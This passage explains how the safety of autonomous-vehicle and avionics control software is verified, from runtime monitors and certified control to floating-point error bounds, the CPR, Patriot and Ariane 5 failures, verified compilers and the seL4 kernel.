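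Sometimes nobody can prove in advance that a fallback is safe, so *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relies on run-time checks instead of requiring that proof. This allows a wider choice of fallbacks, but the checks cannot provide an escape route if the road has none.

A monitored vehicle can also be safe but unable to make progress. If the corridor robot's program keeps requesting full speed 5 cm from the wall, the fallback keeps stopping the robot, and it stays there forever. The liveness theorem for waypoint following shows that some permitted accelerations lead to the waypoint, but an untrusted controller may never choose them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises existing monitors for concentrating on collisions and local manoeuvres without checking whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

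### Making the controller supply evidence

Simplex provides a trusted fallback for the controller but not for perception. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) consider this the central weakness for cars, where interpreting sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than control. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the main controller, the monitor and the fallback all act as if the road were empty.

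Jackson and colleagues argue against the obvious remedy of giving the monitor its own, simpler perception. They say such a monitor cannot be simple enough to verify, avoid unnecessary braking and reliably prevent collisions all at once. In snow, for example, a monitor that brakes whenever a laser reflection is close will brake for snowflakes. If it ignores close reflections until they make up 10 percent of the total, it will miss a motorcycle that produces a smaller share. Distinguishing snow from a motorcycle takes a filter, which makes the monitor hard to verify.

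Their alternative, certified control, leaves the filtering to the main controller, which must then justify its result. With each proposed action, it submits a certificate containing sensor readings that support the action. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it.

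The main example uses LiDAR, a laser scanner. Every reflection is evidence that the straight line from the scanner to that point is clear. To justify driving on, the controller submits points spread across the lane, leaving out those it has classified as snow. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size. If so, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. A real obstacle leaves a larger gap in the points than scattered snowflakes do when the controller removes them.

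Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale race car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates for a clear path despite the confetti. The team then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the hole this left. The trials show that the mechanism works on two kinds of scene, but they do not establish an error rate.

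The monitor took 32 lines of code, and the team verified it with a proof by hand. The part of the controller that produces the certificate took 2,162 lines, of which 2,064 are in two general-purpose libraries and 98 were written for the task. It is almost 70 times as long as the monitor mainly because of the libraries, which a verifier can now ignore, rather than the difficulty of filtering snow. In an earlier version of *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues also tested certificates for lane markings found by a camera.

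The guarantee covers only obstacles that are both tall and wide, so a tall, thin pole can fit between the points. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap in the points, so the car stops for both. It also stops on an empty road if a bug prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues defend this as normal practice for critical software that has detected its own failure, but concede that it is a bigger problem when stopping is risky.

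Certified control removes the dependence on shared perception software, but the sensors remain in the trusted base. If there is a glass door ahead, the reflections from the wall behind it are genuine, correctly signed and dense enough to pass every check. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own additional sensor, with the controller telling it only where to look. This would help detect the door if the extra sensor worked on a different principle, such as ultrasound, which glass reflects.

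## From real numbers to computer arithmetic

A monitor protects a vehicle only if its comparisons are correct. The proofs behind those comparisons use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A processor stores each value in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or 64, and rounds off whatever does not fit.

### How a correct test gives a wrong answer

Control software often uses floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format (double precision) holds about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format (single precision) holds about 7. Both formats are binary, and one tenth has an endless expansion in binary, as one third does in decimal, so the processor stores the nearest number it can represent. These small errors carry over into sums. In double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004.

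An error in the seventeenth digit hardly matters when a program is only calculating a distance, but it can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a robot may drive only if the wall is more than 0.3 m away, and the program gets the distance by adding 0.1 m and 0.2 m. The exact sum is 0.3 m, so the proof requires the robot not to drive. The computed sum is slightly larger, by far less than the width of an atom, so the program lets the robot drive.

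The order of operations matters too. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two algebraically equal formulas can therefore give different results on a processor, and a programmer who rearranges a proved formula can change the outcome of a test near its boundary.

Computers add and multiply integers exactly, but only within a limited range. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647. Suppose a programmer uses such integers for the corridor robot's test, d ≥ εV, with V as 250,000 micrometres per second and ε as 220,000 microseconds. The product, 55 billion, is too large, and on most processors it wraps round to −834,574,848. Every distance exceeds this negative threshold, so the test always passes and the robot may drive at full speed even when it is touching the wall.

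### A collision monitor with a margin of one picometre

Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2025), in *HELIX*, dealt with rounding in a collision monitor for a ground robot. HELIX is a system that turns mathematical formulas into low-level code through a series of proved translations. The monitor runs at every sensor sample and triggers emergency braking if an obstacle is too close. It is meant to ensure that the robot never hits anything while it is moving, although an obstacle may still run into it. The robot may proceed if

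`D > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(½·A·ε² + ε·(v + V))`

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed and ε the time between samples. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the time before the next sample, during which the robot may speed up and the obstacle may keep approaching. For a robot at 10 m/s with b = 4 m/s², A = 2 m/s², V = 2 m/s and ε = 0.1 s, the threshold is 19.3 m.

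D is the larger of the differences between the robot's and the obstacle's x and y coordinates. It never exceeds the straight-line distance, so the choice is cautious. It also avoids a square root, which would add another rounding error.

An earlier proof in KeYmaera X covers this formula in exact arithmetic. No ordinary floating-point program can agree with it in every case, so Zaliva and colleagues set a one-sided requirement: whenever the exact formula gives "unsafe", the program must give "unsafe" too. That makes three of the four possible outcomes acceptable:

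| Exact formula | Program | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Safe | Unsafe | Yes, though the robot stops unnecessarily |
| Unsafe | Safe | No |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes |

To rule out the third outcome, the team needed a limit on the rounding error. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so their absolute error grows with their size, and a limit on the error requires a limit on the inputs. The team chose ranges wide enough for their robot and an ordinary car:

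| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Robot's speed, v | 0 to 20 m/s |
| Obstacle's top speed, V | 0 to 20 m/s |
| Robot's acceleration, A | 0 to 5 m/s² |
| Robot's braking rate, b | 1 to 6 m/s² |
| Time between samples, ε | 0.01 to 0.1 s |
| Each coordinate | −5,000 to 5,000 m |

The error in D can be checked by hand. Two coordinates in this range can differ by up to 10,000 m. Neighbouring double-precision numbers between 8,192 and 16,384 are about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes the result by at most half of that, or 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m.

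Computing the threshold on the right-hand side takes several operations, each with its own rounding. Zaliva and colleagues used Gappa, a tool that bounds accumulated rounding errors, to show that the total error is at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ m. The program has no branches before its final comparison, so they could analyse its calculations as a single expression. They had to analyse the finished program because HELIX rearranges formulas to make them run faster. HELIX proves that each rearrangement is correct in exact arithmetic, but gives no general guarantee about its effect on rounding.

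The two limits add up to 1.11 × 10⁻¹² m. The program now reports "safe" only if D exceeds the threshold by more than this margin. The exact D is then above the exact threshold, even if rounding has raised D and lowered the threshold by the full limits.

The margin the team needed to cover rounding errors is about a hundredth of the width of an atom. A margin of a kilometre would also meet the requirement, but the robot would hardly ever move. A position sensor that is wrong by 10 cm has an error 90 billion times larger than the margin the team needed. A developer with limited time should therefore work on the sensor first, provided someone has established that rounding errors stay this small.

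Rounding errors would be larger in some designs. In single precision, neighbouring values near 10,000 metres are about a millimetre apart. If the program measured coordinates from the centre of the Earth, about 6.4 million metres away, the spacing would be half a metre.

The analysis also depends on three constants that HELIX does not calculate. Other software computes them beforehand from V, A, b and ε, since these stay the same for a given robot. The error limit holds only if that software uses standard IEEE 754 floating-point arithmetic and follows the team's formulas exactly. One constant is 1/(2b), which is 0.08333… for b = 6 m/s². If an engineer typed in 0.083, the threshold at 20 m/s would be 13 cm too short, an error larger than the sensor's.

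The proved margin also assumes that the inputs stay within their ranges. The cars in the RSS example drive at 25 m/s, which is outside the speed range, so the margin does not apply to them until someone repeats the analysis with larger limits.

### Tests that can return "unknown"

HELIX does its analysis before the robot drives. The alternative is to track the uncertainty in the computed values while the program runs. In interval arithmetic, the program stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact value always lies between them.

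Bohrer and colleagues used this method with 32-bit integers for the corridor robot's monitor. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. With a threshold εV of 5.5 cm, the test d ≥ εV is true if the distance d is known to be between 5.6 and 5.8 cm, false if it is known to be between 5.1 and 5.3 cm, and unknown if it is only known to be between 5.3 and 5.7 cm. When the result is unknown, the fallback stops the robot unless the command was already to stop.

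The method handles overflow in the same way. The program calculates each result in 64 bits and replaces the upper limit with infinity if the result is too large for 32. With the product of 55 billion, the threshold's upper limit would be infinite, so the test could never give "true". Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that whenever the interval test gives "true" or "false", the exact test gives the same answer.

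Intervals could also represent sensor error. A laser reading of 5.5 cm with an error of up to 3 cm would become the interval from 2.5 to 8.5 cm. Bohrer and colleagues mention this possibility, but their program treats each reading as exact.

Simple interval arithmetic ignores connections between quantities. If d is between 5 and 6, it calculates d − d as the interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. In long formulas, this can widen the intervals until too many tests return "unknown" and the vehicle keeps stopping unnecessarily.

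Other tools combine the two approaches. SPIRAL, the code generator that suggests optimisations to HELIX, can produce a version of the collision monitor that estimates its rounding error as it runs. It returns 1 for "safe", 0 for "unsafe" and −1 if it cannot reliably determine the answer. Titolo's *Taming Floating-Point Rounding Errors with Proofs* describes ReFlow, a tool that generates C code from a specification in real numbers. The code issues a warning whenever rounding might make it take a different branch from the one the specification requires. NASA uses ReFlow for tasks including geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside or outside a given area.

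A ground robot can respond to "unknown" by stopping. Software that has to report where an aircraft is has no such easy way out.

### An aircraft hundreds of miles from its reported position

Aircraft broadcast their positions to each other and to the ground through a system called ADS-B. A position message has only 35 bits for latitude and longitude. Rounding each coordinate to 17 bits would make positions accurate only to about 300 m. The Compact Position Reporting (CPR) algorithm is accurate to about 5 m because it leaves out the part of the position that rarely changes.

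For latitude, one of CPR's two message formats divides the globe into zones of 6 degrees, or 360 nautical miles (667 km), and each zone into 131,072 bins. The aircraft sends only the number of its bin. Every zone contains a bin with that number, so the receiver has to work out which zone the aircraft is in. If it already knows the aircraft's approximate position, it picks the matching bin nearest to that position. Otherwise, it combines two messages that use slightly different zone sizes.

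Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions. In *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues examined the algorithm in PVS, a theorem prover, and found that the published standard contains a mistake unrelated to processor rounding. According to the standard, decoding with a reference position works if the aircraft is within half a zone of that position. In one of their counterexamples, the aircraft is at latitude 5.99999997765 degrees and the reference position is at 2.99999998882 degrees. The two are slightly less than 3 degrees apart, which meets the requirement, but decoding fails.

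But the aircraft sends the number of the bin whose centre is nearest. This is bin 0, centred at exactly 6 degrees, which is slightly more than 3 degrees from the reference position. The other bin 0, centred on the equator, is slightly less than 3 degrees away, so the receiver places the aircraft on the equator, 360 nautical miles from its true position. The standard had applied the half-zone limit to the aircraft's position, when it should apply to the centre of the aircraft's bin.

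Dutle and colleagues proved that decoding always works in exact arithmetic if the limit is corrected to half a zone minus half a bin, about 2.5 m less than before. They also corrected a similar mistake in the rule for combining two messages. The longitude part of the proof for that rule alone took 763 commands.

Rounding made the problem much worse. The team compared a straightforward single-precision program with the standard's tables of correct results. The program got 162 of 232 encodings wrong, as well as 46 of 116 positions decoded from a reference and 28 of 116 decoded from two messages. In double precision, the standard's latitude formula gave a bin number that was off by one in 27,259 of about 4.3 billion cases.

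*Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (Dutle, Moscato and colleagues, 2021), an extended study, gives an example from near the South Pole, at latitude −77.368 degrees and longitude 180 degrees. After encoding and decoding in single precision, the position is about 1,500 nautical miles off, although single precision can store that latitude to within half a metre. The study explains that small errors grow this large because CPR repeatedly rounds numbers down to whole numbers and takes remainders after division. If a value that should be exactly 1 comes out as 0.999999, rounding down gives 0, so an error of a millionth becomes an error of 1. When that number identifies a zone, the decoded position shifts by hundreds of miles.

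A margin like HELIX's would not help here, because either neighbouring zone could be the wrong one. Dutle and colleagues instead rewrote the formulas so that the critical steps involve no rounding at all. Latitude arrives as a 32-bit integer n. With z zones, the bin number for a northern latitude is

`⌊(n·z + 2¹⁴)·2⁻¹⁵⌋ − 2¹⁷·⌊(n·z + 2¹⁴)·2⁻³²⌋`

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The product n·z is a whole number small enough for double precision to hold exactly, and multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent. The encoding is therefore always exact. Decoding still needs a division, which does introduce rounding, but the team proved that the result is less than half a bin from the exact answer.

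The team first proved in PVS that the rewritten formulas equal the original ones in exact arithmetic. They then used Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, with Gappa and another automatic prover to show that the C code matches the rewritten formulas closely enough. They also verified a second program that uses only 32-bit unsigned integers. According to NASA's project page *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, the two programs became the reference implementations in the next version of the international standard.

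### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to an error in calculating time.

The battery's computer counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count to seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so every tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. The errors accumulated for as long as the system ran, and shifted the area of sky in which the radar looked for its target:

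| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (s) | Shift of search area (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the search area. The battery in Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The arithmetic was poor but good enough for the system's original purpose. The designers expected the Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. An error limit calculated for the original conditions would have been correct, but it would not have covered the conditions at Dhahran.

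The Army learned of the problem two weeks earlier, when Israeli data showed a loss of accuracy after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems that long, and they did not calculate when tracking would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so restarting every few hours would have prevented the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

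### Ariane 5 and a number from Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was converting a 64-bit floating-point number that depended on horizontal speed to a signed 16-bit integer, and the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold.

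The computer detected this overflow, unlike the one in the corridor robot's threshold, which wrapped round silently. Its specification required it to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

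The engineers knew that such conversions could overflow, and they protected four of the seven variables they had identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, the rocket they had developed the software for, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

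An automatic range check might not have found the error. Given Ariane 4's speeds, it would have correctly shown that the number fits into 16 bits. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the system's reviewers and testers did not have the right speeds. Ariane 5 also did not need the calculation. It was part of a procedure for aligning the sensors before lift-off, which continued into the flight because of a requirement for Ariane 4.

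The shutdown rule was also based on the assumption that failures come from random hardware faults. Switching to an identical backup makes sense for those faults, but it does not help when both units share a design error. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate, that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values their code handles, and that specifications and tests include trajectory data. The European Space Agency announced the findings in *Ariane 501* (1996) and committed to all the recommendations, including tests of the reference system's electronics on simulated real trajectories.

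## From control law to machine code

A rounding analysis like the one for the HELIX monitor starts from a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Someone still has to show that the vehicle's program performs that sequence. Suppose a control law keeps two numbers, x and y, and updates both in every cycle:

`new x = 0.72·x − 0.54·y`

`new y = 0.54·x + 0.72·y`

A programmer might turn this into two lines of C:

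`x = 0.72*x - 0.54*y;`

`y = 0.54*x + 0.72*y;`

The program overwrites x in the first line, so the second line uses the new x where the law uses the old one. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the law gives 0.54 for y and the program gives about 0.39.

Developers can guard against such errors by proving a property of the source code, for example that x and y never exceed some limit. They can also use translation validation, which compares each finished program with the model it came from. A third option is a verified compiler, which comes with a machine-checked proof that every program it compiles behaves the same way before and after compilation. Most projects combine these methods, none of which covers everything.

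### Proving properties of the source code

In the control law above, x² + y² shrinks by 19 percent in every cycle, so if it starts at 1 or less, it stays there. Control engineers call a quantity that never grows in this way a Lyapunov function, and they often work one out anyway when they design a stable controller. In *From Control Systems to Control Software*, Feron (2010) proposed carrying this function over into the code. The engineer writes the condition x² + y² ≤ 1 as a comment before and after the update, and a proof tool checks that the lines in between preserve it.

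The sum of squares is necessary because an analyser that tracks x and y separately can establish only that each lies between −1 and 1. Under those bounds, x could be as large as 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26 after one cycle, and the computed range keeps growing with every cycle, although the real values shrink.

The faulty program also passes this check. Its sum of squares shrinks by at least 18 percent per cycle, so the proof succeeds even though the controller is not the one the engineer designed. A proof about source code covers only the property that someone wrote down, and a limit on a controller's internal numbers does not show that the car won't hit anything.

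*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) includes the car's motion in the proof. The method first calculates a safe set of states from which some permitted command can keep the car safe indefinitely. A tool called CBMC then searches the controller's actual C++ code for a case where the car is in the set but the code's command takes it outside by the next cycle, 0.2 seconds later. If no such case exists, the car never leaves the set, by the same induction as for the corridor robot. CBMC also checks for programming errors such as integer overflow and access outside an array.

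The team checked seven controllers of common types, four for adaptive cruise control and three for lane keeping:

| Task | Controller | Lines of code | Result | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Proportional | 10 | unsafe command found | 3.0 |
| Cruise | Nonlinear | 15 | unsafe command found | 5.1 |
| Cruise | Model-predictive | 5,521 | verified | 6.1 |
| Cruise | Neural network | 1,672 | unsafe command found | 21.4 |
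| Lane | Proportional-integral | 8 | unsafe command found | 2.5 |
| Lane | Geometric | 12 | unsafe command found | 4.9 |
| Lane | Model-predictive | 1,521 | verified | 7.8 |

Only the two model-predictive controllers passed. They calculate several cycles ahead and choose commands that respect the safety limits throughout. The shortest programs failed because they use too little information. The proportional cruise controller, for example, uses its own speed and the distance to the car ahead, but not that car's speed. At 15 m/s, 34 m behind a car that is barely moving, its following time is 2.3 seconds. This is more than the 1.8 seconds it aims for, so it accelerates. Braking at the permitted 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 m, leaving a gap of 6 m, but after one cycle of accelerating it can no longer keep the required 5 m.

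A controller that fails this check may still never crash in ordinary driving. The safe set includes every state from which an ideal controller could recover, and a cautious controller might never enter the worst of them. Sometimes retuning is enough to fix a failure, as with the geometric controller, which passed once the team doubled one of its parameters.

The two successful proofs assume that the controlled car can brake at 4 m/s² and that the car ahead brakes at no more than 2 m/s², whereas the RSS example allowed for 8 m/s². The proofs therefore do not cover an emergency stop by the car ahead. Nenchev and colleagues also assume that perception is perfect and that the lower-level software for engine, brakes and steering carries out commands as modelled. CBMC follows loops only up to a set number of iterations, so they used only finite loops and set the limit high enough to cover the longest.

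Deciding when to change lanes involves more logic and less arithmetic. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian of Chalmers University of Technology applied several formal techniques to existing lane-change software that was still in development in their 2019 industrial case study, *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*. Some techniques searched a model of the software for forbidden states, and another proved conditions attached to program code. They concluded that no single method was enough and that the right level of detail for the models and properties was hard to find. A coarse model can leave out the faulty line, while a detailed one may be too large to search and has to change whenever the code does.

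### Comparing a program with its model

Many control engineers draw their controllers as block diagrams in Simulink, and a code generator called Embedded Coder turns the diagrams into C. Park, Pajic and colleagues, in *LCV*, present a tool that checks the result. Their Linear Controller Verifier handles controllers whose outputs are sums of constant multiples of their inputs and stored values. Any such controller can be written with four matrices:

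`z(next) = A·z + B·u`

`y = C·z + D·u`

Here u is the input, y the output and z the controller's memory. The tool extracts one set of matrices from the diagram and another from the C code. The two need not be identical, since a code generator may store the same information in a different form. The tool therefore removes any redundant memory and looks for a matrix T that converts one form of memory into the other:

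`A₂ = T·A₁·T⁻¹,  B₂ = T·B₁,  C₂ = C₁·T⁻¹,  D₂ = D₁`

If such a T exists, the two controllers give the same outputs for the same inputs. The small program with the overwritten x would fail this test because a change of form by T cannot alter the sum of the diagonal entries of A, and that sum is 1.44 for the law and about 1.15 for the program.

Park and colleagues tried the tool on a PID controller, a standard type that reacts to the current error, its running sum and its rate of change. They had used Salsa, a research tool, to improve the generated code's numerical accuracy. One of the improved versions calculated one variable incorrectly and added the running-sum term twice. Salsa's developers confirmed this previously unknown bug.

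Park and colleagues deliberately put the other bug, which was already known, into the code to test their verifier, and the verifier caught it. Seven consecutive versions of Embedded Coder, from 2015a to 2017b, could declare a controller's memory inside the function that runs in each cycle, so the controller lost its stored values between cycles. With the gains in the paper and a constant error of 1, the running-sum term should reach 13.8 after 20 seconds, but it would stay at 0.14 if the sum restarted from zero in every cycle. A test that ran the function only once would not reveal the bug.

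The tool also confirmed the generated code for a quadrotor's controller. The tool tolerates small numerical differences, 0.00001 in these trials, and a control engineer must establish that differences of this size are harmless. It cannot handle a controller that branches on its input, which excludes even a program with a simple limit on the command, such as "never brake harder than 4 m/s²".

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) do the same kind of check for run-time monitors in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. NASA engineers write such monitors in Copilot, a language that treats each measurement as an endless stream of values, and a compiler turns them into C. The team's tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the generated C program behaves like the monitor it was compiled from.

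The example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. The C program keeps the five values in an array and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier first proves that the array initially holds the same values as the stream. It then assumes that they match at some arbitrary moment, runs both versions one step further, and proves that they still match. For this second part, an automatic solver proves 44 small claims: ten that stored values are equal, 30 that the program stays within its array, and four that it switches the heating at the right times with the right arguments.

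The tool found several bugs in Copilot's compiler. In one, a function that should return the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. Others caused unsafe memory access or incorrect C code. The Copilot developers have fixed all of them.

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with verified monitors that gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The flight team supplied the proof that the C code was correct, but relied on random tests and measurements to show that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits. Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft.

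By default, CopilotVerifier treats floating-point operations as unknown functions and proves only that both versions apply the same operations to the same values. If rounding made the aircraft monitor give the wrong answer, both versions would give that answer and the proof would still succeed.

The other gap is between the program that is checked and the one that flies. CopilotVerifier uses the Clang compiler to translate the C code into LLVM, an intermediate language between C and machine code, and examines the result. It always switches Clang's optimisations off, because they can rearrange the program so much that the comparison fails. Engineers may then compile the flight version with optimisations on or with a different compiler, and have to trust that this doesn't change what the program does. Scott and colleagues consider the risk small, since Clang is well tested and Copilot uses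 only a simple part of C.

### Verified compilers

Ordinary compilers contain errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct in the proof assistant Coq. Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert only in the parts that the proof did not cover.

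A compiler proof covers every program the compiler accepts, so developers can change a controller without proving the translation again. But a verified compiler also preserves mistakes in the source program, including the overwritten x. For C, the guarantee does not apply if the program does something the language leaves undefined, such as adding 42 to a signed 32-bit integer of 2,147,483,606 or more, because the sum no longer fits. A compiler proof also does not normally limit how long the resulting program takes to run, so the controller could still miss its deadline.

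### VeriPhy: from a proved model to a robot

The corridor robot's toolchain, VeriPhy, uses a verified compiler as the last link in a chain of proofs. Bohrer and colleagues start from the proved model and generate what they call a sandbox, a program that surrounds the untrusted controller with the monitors and the fallback. Three theorem provers share the work:

| Link | Prover | What the proof establishes |
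|---|---|---|
| Model | KeYmaera X | The corridor rule keeps d ≥ 0 |
| Sandbox | KeYmaera X | So does the sandbox, whatever the untrusted controller requests |
| Arithmetic | Isabelle/HOL | A test that passes with 32-bit intervals also passes with exact numbers |
| Source program | HOL4 | The generated program does only what the sandbox allows |
| Machine code | HOL4 | The compiled program behaves like the source program |

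The source program is written in CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has been verified in HOL4. The compiler produces code for common processors, including the ARM chips in many small robots.

Each prover was the best available for its part. KeYmaera X handles differential equations well but does not model a processor's integers, while HOL4 had the compiler but no theory of hybrid systems. Isabelle/HOL could connect the two because it had a formal definition of differential dynamic logic and libraries for machine integers.

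With several provers, a formula could mean slightly different things in different tools. To guard against this, KeYmaera X writes out its whole proof, about 200,000 steps for the largest examples, and a separate program checks every step. The team proved in Isabelle/HOL that this checker accepts only valid proofs, provided the arithmetic facts in them are true. Running the checker inside Isabelle would have taken days, so they translated it by hand into HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML. The compiled version checked the corridor proof in 6.5 seconds.

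The trusted base, meaning everything that has to be right without a proof, includes:

- the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 well-tested lines of code
- the hand translation between them
- a small program that reads in the exported proofs
- the solvers that decide facts about real arithmetic
- whatever keeps the untrusted controller from writing into the sandbox's memory

KeYmaera X is largely absent from this list, because a false safety proof would go undetected only if both KeYmaera X and the checker accepted it.

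The sandbox also depends on the robot's drivers. It calls six outside functions, for example to read the sensors or set the motor speed, and about 150 lines of HOL4 define what each must do. The sensor function must return the true distance, but an engineer writes its body in ordinary C, and nobody verifies that code. A compiler would catch the error in the paper's printed example, which misspells the name of the array that holds the readings, but it would accept a driver that returned the previous reading whenever the laser failed.

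The final theorem also allows the program to end with an out-of-memory error. The robot would then keep driving at its last speed unless something else stopped the motors. The sandbox clears unused memory after every cycle to make the program's timing more predictable.

The units used on the real robot kept the numbers small. Speed was in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so their product was in micrometres, and εV was 250 × 220 = 55,000. The largest distance in the trial was 750,000 micrometres, far below the 32-bit limit.

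The team started the robot 75 cm from an obstacle and set speeds from 10 to 25 cm per second. The robot stopped about 3 cm from a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. It also stopped before reaching an approaching obstacle, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The paper plots four runs on the real robot, which show that the generated code can drive a machine without stopping it needlessly. They don't show how often a driver or sensor breaks the proof's assumptions.

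### HELIX: from a formula to LLVM

VeriPhy's 32-bit integers are adequate for a slow robot, but many control programs need floating-point numbers and must run fast on cheap processors. HELIX, the system behind the collision monitor with the tiny rounding margin, addresses both needs. It uses Coq to check every rearrangement that the code generator SPIRAL produces, and rejects any that is wrong.

On its way to LLVM, a formula passes through several intermediate languages, each closer to the machine:

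| What changes | How HELIX checks it |
|---|---|
| The formula becomes a network of simple operations | One proved rule for each rewriting step |
| Operations on whole vectors become loops | One proved rule for each rewriting step |
| Vectors become blocks of memory | An automatic proof for each program |
| The network becomes a list of commands | An automatic proof for each program |
| Real numbers become floating-point numbers | A separate error analysis for each application |
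| The commands become LLVM code | A compiler proved once, with some restrictions |

HELIX therefore uses translation validation for most of the process and a verified compiler for the final stage. Before proving that compiler correct, the developers tested it on twelve programs by running each one on random inputs before and after translation and comparing the results. The collision monitor, the most complex of the twelve, compiled to 368 lines of LLVM code.

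The final theorem covers only this monitor. It states that, for inputs within the specified ranges, the LLVM code never reports "safe" when the exact formula gives "unsafe". Zaliva and colleagues describe HELIX as a framework because most of its parts are reusable, but each new formula needs its own error analysis and a final proof that joins the parts.

They also did several steps by hand for the one example. HELIX cannot yet read SPIRAL's log, so they picked out and applied the rewriting rules themselves, and they translated SPIRAL's intermediate formulas into HELIX's notation. They also proved some routine facts about which vector entries are in use. They expect to be able to automate all of this.

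The proof stops at LLVM because nobody had a verified translator from there to machine code. Zaliva and colleagues leave that step to other projects, and until one of them succeeds, an ordinary LLVM compiler has to produce the machine code. HELIX also does not yet use LLVM's instructions for calculating with several numbers at once, because the formal definition of LLVM it relies on does not fully support them. As a result, the code runs slower than SPIRAL's rearrangements would allow.

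HELIX also leaves a gap at the start of the chain. It takes as given the monitor formula that KeYmaera X proved safe, and a person has to make sure that the formula entered in Coq is the same one. VeriPhy covers this step with a proof. The verified code only checks whether it is safe to proceed. Other software has to read the sensors, call the monitor on time and apply the brakes.

### A helicopter under attack

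All these proofs assume that no other program on the same computer interferes with the verified one. A bug in a camera driver could overwrite the monitor's memory, and an attacker could do so on purpose. The operating system's kernel, which controls access to memory and the processor, is supposed to prevent this.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, and its largest trial in a vehicle took place on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. The trial was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017 with the aim of making vehicles hard to hack.

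seL4's developers had proved in Isabelle/HOL that its C code refines an abstract specification. This rules out crashes and common security holes such as writing past the end of an array. Further proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rights: a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, or read data it has no permission to read.

The developers then extended the guarantee to machine code without a verified compiler. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, proved that the output of gcc, a standard C compiler, matched the C source. This worked for every function in the original proof at a low optimisation level and for most of them at a higher level. They left out the parts written directly in assembly language and the code that accesses hardware devices.

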